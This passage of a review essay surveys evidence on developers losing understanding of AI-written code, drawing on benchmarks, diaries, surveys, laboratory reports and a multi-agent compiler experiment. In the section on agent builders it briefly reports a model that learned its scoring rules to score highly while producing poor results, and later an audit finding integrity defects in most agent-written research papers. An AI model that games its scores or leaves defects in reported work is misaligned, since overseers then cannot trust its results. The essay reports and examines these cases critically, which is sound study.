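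| Most common agent refactorings | Share | Common developer refactorings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a label to a method | 22.5% | Change who may access an attribute | 5.9% |
| Add a label to a parameter | 12.8% | Move a class | 5.9% |
| Modify a method's label | 10.4% | Extract a method from a longer one | 5.0% |

The three kinds of annotation edit make up about 46% of the agents' refactorings, but Claude Code made most of these edits. It made 16,780 of the 36,196 refactorings in only 22 commits, and over 91% of its refactorings concerned annotations. Copilot's refactorings were more like those of developers. A developer may have asked for exactly these annotation edits. The data date from 2025 or earlier.

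The refactorings did little to improve code quality, whether developers or agents made them. Developers' refactoring commits added an average of 2.4 code smells. Only Cursor's added significantly more (19.9), and that result is based on seven commits.

Agents make deeper changes when they have a tool's report of what is wrong. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs twice, once on its own and once with reports from CodeScene, which scores code from 1 to 10. They counted a refactoring as effective if the program still passed its tests and its score rose. The reports raised the share of effective refactorings by 21 to 26 percentage points, but the agent used three to five times as many tokens.

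The reports did harm on the worst code, where the starting score was below a threshold of between 4.9 and 7.1, depending on the programming language, because the agent attempted larger changes and broke more programs. A team that waits until its code has badly eroded may therefore find it harder to get an agent to repair it. The agent used a small model and could not see the tests, so a stronger model with good tests might do better. The measure of success also favours the reports, since both come from CodeScene, Borg's employer.

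All these programs were single files, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can repair an architecture. *REFINE* (2026) cites benchmarks in which agents struggled to understand designs spanning several modules and to carry out multi-step refactorings.

Some experienced developers nevertheless leave all their refactoring to agents. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes the programmer Steinberger, who spends about 20% of his time having agents refactor, which includes removing duplicated code and reorganising files. Another programmer, Hashimoto, once got the foundation of a program wrong and restructured it by hand so that agents would succeed in later sessions. A complexity report might have pointed him to a long function, but he had to know what the program was for to see that its foundation was wrong.

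## What developers and students report

People who maintain code written by agents have described their experiences in diaries, blog posts, interviews and surveys. Unlike benchmarks, which measure the code, these accounts can show how someone ends up responsible for code they don't understand and how they discover that they don't understand it.

Such accounts can't show how common the problem is. People who got into trouble have more to write about than people who didn't, and a developer who has never had to change her AI-written code may not know that she doesn't understand it. Developers who don't mention the problem may also still have it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* examined what four prominent programmers had written about agents, and found that only Hashimoto explicitly discussed maintaining his own understanding. Willison, one of the other three, has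 written elsewhere about getting lost in his own projects.

### Students' diaries

Ahmad collected 621 diary entries from 207 students on a software engineering course at Karlstad University. Over eight weeks, teams of four to six students built an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. They worked in two-week rounds, so they often had to return to code from an earlier round. They could use any AI tools, and most often mentioned ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and GitHub Copilot. The diaries did not count towards their grades, so they had less reason to hide what they didn't understand.

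Ahmad found four ways in which comprehension debt built up:

1. Students added AI-written code without knowing why it worked. Some pasted a screen layout into ChatGPT, described the changes they wanted and used the file it returned. One student later struggled with even the simplest syntax when the code had to change.
2. Students showed a chat assistant a fragment of their code, and its answer did not fit the rest of the project. They then had to adapt code that they often didn't understand well enough to adapt.
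3. Students came to rely on AI, so they read less documentation and worked through fewer errors themselves. One called ChatGPT a "crutch".
4. Students failed to notice that the AI was wrong, and found out only when the program ran.

The second is the least convincing source of debt. One student had to debug database queries because ChatGPT lacked information about how the database was built, and probably learned something about the database in the process. The second is also the most dated, because coding agents can now read the whole project.

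The evidence for the fourth is indirect, because people can't write diary entries about errors they never noticed. The students Ahmad quotes on this point had all realised the AI could be wrong, and one solved the problem with teammates instead.

AI also helped some students understand their code. They asked it to explain errors and unfamiliar concepts, or learned about built-in functions from it. One rewrote AI-generated code and made sure it was clear before using it.

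Ahmad thinks the first three patterns make the fourth more likely. A student who knows little about databases asks an AI to write the queries, and so misses the work that would have taught her about databases. She is then no better at judging the next answer, and relies on the AI again. Ahmad argues that telling students to check the AI's work is not enough, because those who most need to check it are the least likely to know how.

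This loop is plausible, but Ahmad did not test the students' knowledge or report how many showed each pattern. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who checked the agent's edits file by file had also done better on the background quiz. That fits the idea that people need knowledge to check code, but it doesn't show that relying on AI stopped the other students from gaining it.

The student team that Storey taught could no longer make simple changes to its software by week seven or eight. Storey does not say in her post whether the team used AI, so the case shows that a team in a hurry can lose track of its own software within two months, but not that AI was to blame. The students first blamed messy code, so people may be wrong about the cause even when they are right that something has gone wrong.

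### What practitioners write

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026. Individual practitioners wrote 58 of them as articles, and 11 came from companies. In these accounts, developers discover the debt when they have to change code, explain it or deal with an incident. Some find they cannot explain a function they merged, even though it passes its tests. Others have an outdated understanding of what the system does.

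The writers blame several things for this:

- AI-generated code looks polished, which makes reviewers less suspicious. One writer's "lizard brain" whispers that it seems fine.
- Agents produce code faster than a team can study it, and reviewers respond by reading less carefully.
- Agents don't know what a team has agreed in conversation, so they fill the gaps with assumptions.
- Managers reward speed, and under a deadline it is easier to accept code than to understand it.
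- Unnecessarily complicated code is hard to recognise as unnecessary once it is in the codebase.

Developers report that faults take longer to fix and that small changes break other parts of the code. One contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who knows the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does, though these times are illustrative, not measured. Developers start to avoid code they don't trust, and work piles up with the few people who still understand the system. New employees take longer to settle in because their colleagues can't explain past decisions. Some writers also describe anxiety, or feeling less like a craftsman than a factory manager.

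The review also collects signs that a team could look for. Most of them have other possible causes:

| Proposed sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Failures take longer to repair | Agents already fix the easy ones |
| A larger share of changes cause failures | The code is worse, or the team is changing riskier parts |
| Developers paste error messages into a chat without first guessing the cause | It is the quickest way to fix a simple fault |
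| A developer can't sketch the architecture | She is new, or has never needed to know it |
| Two engineers can't explain a file that changes often | Somebody else on the team can |

The last sign comes closest to measuring comprehension debt, and a team can rule out the other cause by asking the rest of its members.

The writers propose many remedies. Some want developers to explain each change before merging it, and one suggests having an agent quiz developers and block the change until they can explain it. Others would limit changes to what a person can review in one sitting, write down the reasons for decisions, or keep people closely involved in code for payments and data deletion. None of the writers reports measuring the effect of these proposals. Tavantzis and colleagues advise companies that test understanding to score teams rather than individuals, who might otherwise hide what they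 don't know.

The 76 sources are not all independent. The largest number (16) appeared in March 2026, the month after Storey's post popularized the term "cognitive debt", and many respond to it. The reviewers excluded sources that merely restated her view, but some repetition remains. As evidence that engineers mistake cognitive debt for technical debt, the review quotes a phrase that matches Storey's account of her students word for word. Storey is also one of the reviewers, and her posts are among the sources.

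The search favoured people with complaints because it used phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which a developer who has had no trouble with agents would be unlikely to write. Tavantzis and colleagues therefore don't report how often each theme occurs, and present their findings as patterns in what people write.

### Understanding through shared conventions

For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and then watched 14 developers at work. In the survey, 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. The experience is common, but a respondent could agree after having it only once, so the result is weak evidence of how much comprehension debt anyone has.

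Only 25% of respondents said they read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. The share was around 10% to 13% among people with up to seven years' experience and at least 50% among those with more. People who said they read more carefully also reported accepting fewer faulty changes (a correlation of −0.53). But both answers are self-reported, and people who think of themselves as careful may give the more flattering answer to each.

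The observations are more informative. Each developer spent 45 to 60 minutes building a small web application with their usual AI tools. Midway through, the researchers asked them to explain, repair or change part of what they had made. Three developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Three others could not find it, including two who had checked the program almost entirely by looking at its screens.

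Two developers had typed almost none of their code but navigated it just as quickly. Both worked in teams that shared a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads automatically. The skill made the agent structure the code in a way the developers already knew. Latif and colleagues conclude that a shared convention can let people understand code they neither wrote nor read line by line.

If this is right, a team could reduce its comprehension debt without reviewing more code. Suppose the online shop's conventions put the rules for every payment feature in one place and the code that contacts the bank in another. A developer who had never opened the voucher code could guess where to find the rule on expiry dates. But she would still lack the program's theory, including why vouchers expire after two years and why a refund has to wait for a record from another part of the system.

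The evidence is also thin because it comes from two people, on a new and very small program, minutes after the agent wrote it. One of them creates custom skills and the other makes architectural decisions, so they may have done well because they were good at this kind of work. Researchers could randomly assign developers an agent that either follows their team's conventions or doesn't, then question both groups a month later.

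One junior developer in the observations kept AI-written code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the tokens. He planned to fix any faults later.

### Responsibility without full understanding

Some experienced people don't think they need to understand everything they approve. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion with 22 people at a software conference in July 2026. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 were academics and 6 worked in industry.

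One participant could accept things they did not fully understand if the possible damage was limited. The group agreed that the amount of checking should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change later. Another participant thought people could remain fully responsible for a component without knowing how it works inside, as long as it is well contained and its behaviour can be measured from outside.

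The principle is hard to apply because people need some understanding of a system to judge how much damage a change could do. The developer who merged the refund fix would probably have called it low-risk, since it touched nine tidy files and passed every test. She would have recognized the danger only if she knew that refunds now depended on another part of the system. The principle works better where the system limits the damage by design, for example if a component has no access to payments or customer data.

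The participants also insisted that a person must answer for the result. One said that nobody should be able to say "the AI did it", because checking the work was the developer's job. That responsibility is hard to reconcile with approving work one doesn't understand, and the group did not settle how much understanding accountability requires. Some doubted that one person could answer for a very large system built by AI. They thought that either the AI's supplier would have to pay for damage or the company would need enough staff to oversee the system properly.

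Van Heesch and colleagues also warn of "fly-by approval", in which agents ask for permission so often that people start to agree automatically, as they do with cookie banners. A record of approval then shows who is responsible for a change but not whether the person thought about it.

### When AI also handles the incidents

Developers most urgently need to understand their code when a live system fails. Sylvain Kalache, of the incident-management company Rootly, warned in a conference talk that developers were becoming less familiar with their own code (Kalache (2025), in *From Vibes to Outages*). In a scenario he later acted out on a podcast, Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), an engineer looks up who last changed the broken code and asks that developer for help, a long-established way to speed up a repair. But the developer had an AI write the code and can't explain it.

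AI tools now also help repair software, which could increase comprehension debt even in code that people wrote by hand. Great Circle (2026) argues that an engineer who worked on a service last week may notice if it looks odd today, but if an AI handled last week's problem, she has no recent experience to compare with. This is comprehension debt because it concerns her knowledge of one particular system. Great Circle also predicts that engineers will lose their general skill at finding faults, but more slowly.

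Several writers expect automation to leave engineers with harder incidents. InfoQ (2026) describes a "leftover principle", by which automation takes over routine failures and people handle the unusual ones. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, similarly predicts that engineers will lose the easy cases that teach them how to respond and keep them familiar with a system. A talk published by InfoQ quotes an argument that predates AI, that automated systems rely on the skills of people who used to do the work by hand, and that later generations can't be expected to have those skills.

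These arguments come from experience, and none includes measurements of how well engineers handle incidents before and after adopting such tools. The tools could also save enough time to outweigh the loss. Suppose the shop has 18 routine incidents a month that take an hour each and two hard ones that take four hours each, for a total of 26 hours. If an AI resolved all the routine ones, the engineers would spend less time overall unless the hard ones took 13 hours or more each. Even then, the shop could be worse off, because it may lose more from one very long failure than from several short ones.

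### A survey of engineering leaders

A survey of 300 senior engineering leaders puts numbers on some of these worries. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo therefore benefits if companies believe that AI has made debugging harder. The leaders worked for large American and British companies with complex, critical software, and answered in July and August 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports these results:

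| Leaders' answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months | 81% |
| Release cycles are no faster than before AI | 79% |
| AI-generated code that goes live before engineers fully understand it | 35% |
| Engineers' weekly hours spent debugging | 16.9 |
| Engineers' weekly hours spent producing code | 9.8 |

The 35% figure is the leaders' estimate of what other people understand, not a direct measure of comprehension debt. "Fully" is also a demanding standard, and without a figure for handwritten code, readers can't tell how much difference AI has made. Stokel-Walker attributes the long debugging hours largely to this poorly understood code, but the survey can't establish that, since the same hours could come from worse code or more of it.

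A large company that uses AI to write much of its code will almost certainly have some incidents that involve AI, whether or not AI makes incidents more frequent. This makes the 81% figure less surprising.

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers about their own habits. According to LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Developers are better placed than their managers to report this, but they may still overstate how often they check.

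### How well people judge their own understanding

Several of the experiments described earlier recorded both what people believed and what they did, so they show how far to trust such accounts.

| What people believed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Agent users thought they understood their program less well (Balepur and colleagues) | They scored about 17 percentage points lower |
| Just over half saw no difference in how well they understood their own and generated code (Oertel and colleagues) | People found 88.5% of planted errors in their own code and 80% in generated code |
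| Many thought they had reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly (Khojah and colleagues) | They looked at it for longer, but their eye movements showed no closer reading |
| Developers thought AI made them faster (METR, early 2025) | Their tasks took 19% longer |

Developers who say they have lost track of their code may therefore well be right, but a developer's claim to understand the code is less reliable. The first two rows may differ because the gaps in understanding differed in size. Students noticed a large gap, while many of Oertel and colleagues' participants overlooked a smaller one.

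Measurements give less support to what these accounts say about consequences. Practitioners write that poorly understood code is harder to change, but in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users extended their small games about as well as the other participants, helped by better starting programs. Practitioners, however, usually describe much larger systems that had grown for months. Reverts also did not become more common at the company with the doubling target, but they are a weak sign of comprehension debt.

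Accounts may also miss debt that builds up gradually. A developer might merge a hundred changes and understand each a little less well than if she had written it. If people tend to overlook small gaps, she may not notice the debt until she has to repair something that depends on many of those changes.

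## Reports from AI laboratories and machine-learning codebases

AI companies use their own coding agents heavily, so comprehension debt may build up there sooner than elsewhere. Mistakes in their software can also be harder to notice than mistakes in an online shop, where customers complain if refunds fail. A program that trains or tests an AI model can contain a serious mistake and still run to the end and produce a plausible number.

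### Errors that don't crash anything

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Suppose a program trains a model on two batches of text and needs the average loss per token:

| | Tokens | Total loss | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Batch 2 | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |

The right answer is 1.25, but it would be easy to write code that averages the two batch averages, which gives (2.00 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 1.50. Each token in the short batch then has three times as much influence on the model as each token in the long one. Nothing crashes, and the model still learns, though perhaps not as well as it should.

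Tests can easily miss this mistake. If both test batches have 200 tokens, the two methods give the same answer and the test passes. To spot the problem, a developer has to know that every token should count equally and that real batches differ in length.

A silent error is not in itself a sign that AI was involved, because people make them too. When a large batch doesn't fit in memory, programs often process several small ones and combine the results before adjusting the model, a technique called gradient accumulation. In some widely used training libraries, human-written code combined these results incorrectly until the maintainers fixed it in 2024.

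Other silent errors make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions it has never seen, and a data preparation mistake puts 200 of the 1,000 test questions into its training data. If it memorises those 200, it will score 68%. The team may mistake the extra eight points for progress, and people are less likely to look for a fault when the result is good.

The parts of a machine-learning system also affect each other in ways that are hard to see in the code. If one developer changes how the program divides text into tokens, the batches may become more uneven, and a colleague's old averaging mistake will do more harm. The new change will then look like the cause. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues called this the principle that "changing anything changes everything", as Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) recall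 in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*

A team usually discovers its comprehension debt when something breaks or a change is hard to make. In machine-learning code, there may be no such warning, and the team might abandon a good idea because a faulty experiment made it look useless, without ever discovering the fault.

### People who build coding agents

Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering. The interviews lasted 60 to 75 minutes each. The interviewees came from 12 organisations, and 15 of them worked at large technology companies. Of the 20, ten worked on general-purpose coding agents, eight on agents for particular tasks, such as making programs run faster, and two on supporting infrastructure. The researchers then surveyed 80 people who had built such agents to see whether they agreed with the findings.

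Eighteen of the interviewees used agents in their daily work. Sixteen said they now wrote software faster, and nobody reported a slowdown. One had personally written no code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines.

Reviewers could not keep up with the amount of new code. One interviewee said a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so people had started to give up on reading them. Another described a backlog of pull requests from colleagues who worked quickly but didn't review each other's work.

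The code was also hard to follow. As in the erosion benchmarks, agents tended to add conditions to functions that were already long, even ones they had written themselves. One interviewee found the same 1,000 lines in two places, next to a function that nothing used. The agent had left the old version in place, so readers had to understand both versions.

Some teams knew they were building up a problem. One interviewee described a "landmine" in the AI-generated code that might explode one day, but felt they had to carry on. Another said that people keep moving forward as long as the code runs, then don't know where to begin when they want to refactor it.

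Lyu and colleagues define comprehension debt as the understanding a team knowingly postpones. This is narrower than the other definitions, and nearly the opposite of Osmani's view that the debt builds up without anyone noticing. The difference may come from the study's use of interviews, since people can only report debt they know they have.

One of the two main responses interviewees described was to give maintenance back to the AI. When nobody could understand some faulty code, one interviewee asked an agent to find and fix the fault, then ran regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Only 53.9% of survey respondents rated this practice effective, the lowest figure among the survey's 12 practices.

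The second response was regeneration, which means keeping the specifications, tests and constraints and having AI write the code again when needed. It got a better rating (67.1%), but it was largely one interviewee's vision of the future, so many respondents were probably rating an idea they had never tried. Practices that keep people's knowledge in use got higher ratings. About 84% approved of recording recurring knowledge in files that agents can load, and a similar share approved of making agents stop and ask a person when they lack information.

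Handing repairs back to an agent is only as safe as the tests that check them, and 18 of these 20 teams said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. One team could run the same version of an agent twice and get different scores, which made it hard to tell a new fault from random variation. Another described a model that had learned the scoring rules, so it scored highly while producing terrible results.

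The teams' understanding could also go out of date when they had changed nothing. Most of them relied on other companies' models, and an update to a model could change how their agent behaved. Some of their code existed only to make up for an older model's weaknesses, and it could limit a better model's performance. To remove it safely, a developer has to know which parts were workarounds and which are still necessary, but the reasons were often not written down. One interviewee could get them from the developer who had written the code, but pointed out that the model had no way to do so.

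At one organisation, AI-generated code rose from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. The interviewee who reported this could not say what the additional code was worth.

The interviewees build these agents for a living, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problems, and their complaints deserve some weight. But nobody tested how well they understood their code. Of the 80 survey responses, 55 came through Prolific, a site where people sign up for studies, and respondents rated statements the researchers had written.

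### How much of their code the laboratories leave to AI

The main AI companies publish figures that sound similar but measure different things. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of new code across the company, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article about self-improving AI, gives a separate figure for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

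| Organisation | Share from AI | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Code merged into the codebase |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code, which engineers then approve |
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | 91.3% | Code changes |

Huxiu puts OpenAI's share at between 80% and 90% as well, but OpenAI gave no such figure in its own detailed account that September.

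AI's share of changes can differ greatly from its share of code. Suppose an agent makes nine changes of 20 lines each and a developer makes one of 500 lines. The agent has made 90% of the changes but written only 26% of the lines.

Like authorship metrics, these figures show who or what wrote the code, not how well anyone understands it.

Only 11.9% of DeepMind's pull requests were fully autonomous, which Huxiu explains as having fewer than three rounds of human instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the agent repeatedly or rewrote important parts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on one of its models, likewise reports that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

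The number of rounds is still a poor guide to understanding. An engineer can work out a design carefully and explain it in a single message, while a colleague sends "try again" five times without reading the code. Using rounds to measure understanding could put both changes in the wrong group.

### Fewer reasons to look at the code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents did 3.1 working days of work for every working day of human labour in its research organisation. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to release a system. They also intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

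Agents need less human help than before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats the remaining 75% of those code-writing tasks as failures. That is probably too harsh if the rates cover only work without human help, because some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

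Intervening in an agent's work takes a researcher's time, but it also makes her look at what the agent is doing. As agents improve, she intervenes less and has fewer chances to learn how the code works.

These success rates could easily miss silent errors. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and in September it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic also has Claude judge whether its employees' coding sessions went well. A training program with the averaging mistake would finish without reporting an error, so an AI judge could well count it as a success.

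Anthropic's engineers now direct and review code more than they type it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It may better measure how much code there is to read. An engineer who spent one hour a day reading her own changes in 2024 would now need eight hours at the same speed.

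An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, reads proposed changes at Anthropic before they can merge. When the company ran it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is useful. But if it finds a fault and an agent fixes it, nobody on the team has to learn anything about the code.

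Boonstra (2026), an engineer in the office of Google's chief technology officer, describes a very large pull request for a feature that included rewriting a dashboard. She found that the slow part of the team's work had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

People at the laboratories also ask each other for help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical questions also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic.

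OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, and it does for a researcher with a broken experiment. But asking a colleague for help also spreads knowledge of a system. The colleague learns what keeps going wrong, and the researcher learns who knows that part of the code. One Anthropic employee said small favours between colleagues create "a little mutual awareness", and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

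Another Anthropic employee wrote about days when everything breaks for no apparent reason: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is the clearest description of comprehension debt in the laboratories' reports, but it is one person's remark, and Anthropic chose which remarks to publish.

Agents can also help debug failures. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. But the crashes were easy to notice, and nobody would have asked Claude to investigate a job that had finished with a slightly wrong result.

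### A compiler written by parallel agents

Anthropic has also tried leaving a large program almost entirely to agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

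Each session started with no memory of the earlier ones. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the project. Agents also kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches so the next session could continue from there. Carlini gave some agents special jobs. One merged duplicated code, another criticised the design and reorganised the code, and a third maintained the documentation.

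Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and other feedback. At one point, all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, and they kept overwriting each other's fixes. He solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, to compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If Linux then failed to work, the bug had to involve the files compiled by the new compiler, and the agents could narrow it down by repeating the process with fewer of those files.

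Machine-learning researchers can seldom check their work this way, because their experiments are meant to find out something nobody knows, whereas a C compiler has to do what existing compilers already do. If a new training method scores 68%, researchers have no second program they can run to find out whether the correct score was 60%.

Carlini lists several limitations of the compiler:

- It could not produce compact enough code for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for this step and the compiler's version took more than 60, so it passes the job to GCC.
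- The agents had only begun to write the assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, and both still had faults.
- The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those from GCC, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- It could build many existing projects but not all of them, so it could not replace an ordinary compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, with limited success. New features and repairs often broke things that had worked before. The same thing happened to Storey's students, who no longer knew how their program fitted together. But Carlini thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, and models have improved a great deal since. The experiment can't show whether a person who knew the code well could have made the repairs.

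At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading the 100,000 lines of code once would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The agents wrote the code in two weeks.

An expert could probably understand the code more quickly. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed it and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner thought it looked like a competent textbook implementation. Someone who knows the textbook design can guess where to find things, much as shared conventions helped two of the developers Latif and colleagues observed. Lattner also concluded that designing and looking after the code become more important as AI takes over implementation.

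Carlini used to test companies' products for security holes. He expects this way of working to do more good than harm, but he worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves.

### Errors in automated research

There is hardly any public evidence on how many silent errors AI-written training and evaluation code contains, who finds them, or how long they last. The nearest evidence comes from projects in which AI agents did the research from start to finish.

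In one experiment, Anthropic had AI agents research whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed all the experiments.

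The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is common in research and doesn't mean there was an error. Researchers who design their own experiments usually have some idea of which details the result depends on, but here they would first have to study what the agents did to find out.

In an outside audit, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and American national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers (84%) by nine AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review, and no paper met all the criteria set by scientists.

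The defects were still there when the papers were finished, so the agents had either missed them or left them in. A reviewer who sees only the paper may miss them too. If the code averages incorrectly, the paper's table will look normal but contain wrong numbers, and the reviewer would have to read or rerun the code to find the mistake.

But the audit tested what agents produce by themselves, so it doesn't show how many such defects would survive at a laboratory where researchers supervise the work and have to build on the results. An integrity defect also isn't necessarily a coding error, so the 84% is not an error rate for AI-written research code.

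A laboratory could measure the problem directly by putting the averaging mistake into a copy of its training code and timing how long its researchers took to find it. It could run the test on both human-written and agent-written code to see whether unfamiliarity makes silent errors last longer. It would also have to let some researchers use agents, because agents might find the mistake sooner than anyone who knew the code.

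### Who supplies the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about AI-written code at these companies comes from the companies themselves. All three sell coding agents, so reporting a high share of AI-written code also advertises their products. Their figures are mostly about output, speed and success at tasks.

Laboratories may also stress different things for different audiences. In its October safety report, Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both may be true, since the work can change a lot without the overall pace changing much. But the two statements give very different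 impressions of how much DeepMind relies on AI.

Surveys of employees have similar problems. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's latest model let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true effect was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) had looked at a different staff survey, from the company's February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that such questions rarely get accurate answers.

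METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. A small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the data.

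The assessment was about the speed of research, not whether Anthropic's staff understand their code. Outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to avoid helping other AI developers.

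## Whether people must understand code that AI maintains

A team has comprehension debt only when it lacks understanding that it needs for its work. It can reduce the debt by studying its code, or by arranging the work so that people need to know less. Some programmers think agents will make most knowledge of code unnecessary. If so, a team could own a million lines of code that nobody has read and still have little comprehension debt.

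### The case for leaving code unread

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar objects that the word "debt" makes borrowing sound like a mistake. Families take out mortgages and companies borrow to grow. People in finance call this leverage, because it multiplies both gains and losses. A startup that doesn't know whether anyone wants its product should take on technical debt to find out sooner, and Haldar thinks teams can weigh cognitive debt the same way.

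Haldar's main argument is about abstraction, which he calls a license to forget. A driver doesn't think about the engine, and an app developer doesn't think about the processor. Programmers have moved from machine instructions to compiled languages to cloud services, and each step hid something they used to deal with themselves. Nobody has ever understood a whole system down to its electronics. He concludes that people should understand the right layer, in enough detail for the decision they are making.

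A compiler is the usual example. Programmers write in a language such as C, and hardly anyone reads the machine instructions the compiler produces. If they lose the compiled program, they compile the source again. Haldar thinks that for some kinds of app, which he doesn't name, the specification is already the source and the code is just its output.

People also direct work they can't check themselves. The owner of the online shop has never read its refund code. She judges her developers by their results, and could judge agents the same way. A developer could also put off learning how a module works until she needs to know, if an agent can explain it in ten minutes, since many modules will never need a change.

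Regeneration goes further than maintenance because agents rewrite the program from its specification and tests. Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, calls code disposable once a team routinely replaces it instead of maintaining it. Each version would start without the complexity that accumulates when agents extend their own code. Naur also preferred to discard a dead program's code, but he expected people to write the replacement.

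The programmer Chad Fowler (2026), in *The Phoenix Primitives*, makes the most developed case for this. In his example, a team can safely delete the code of a payment module if it keeps four things:

- a specification of what the module does, such as charging cards and handling declined payments
- evaluations, which are tests that any version must pass
- a boundary, meaning the requests and data formats that other services depend on
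- a provenance record of which specification produced which version, and what prompted it

Programmers divide code into files and layers so that people can find their way around. Fowler argues that a regenerated module doesn't need this, so each version can have a completely different structure. People would put their effort into the specification instead. Specifications are harder to write than documentation because a vague one leads to programs that are wrong in unpredictable ways, while vague documentation can still be useful.

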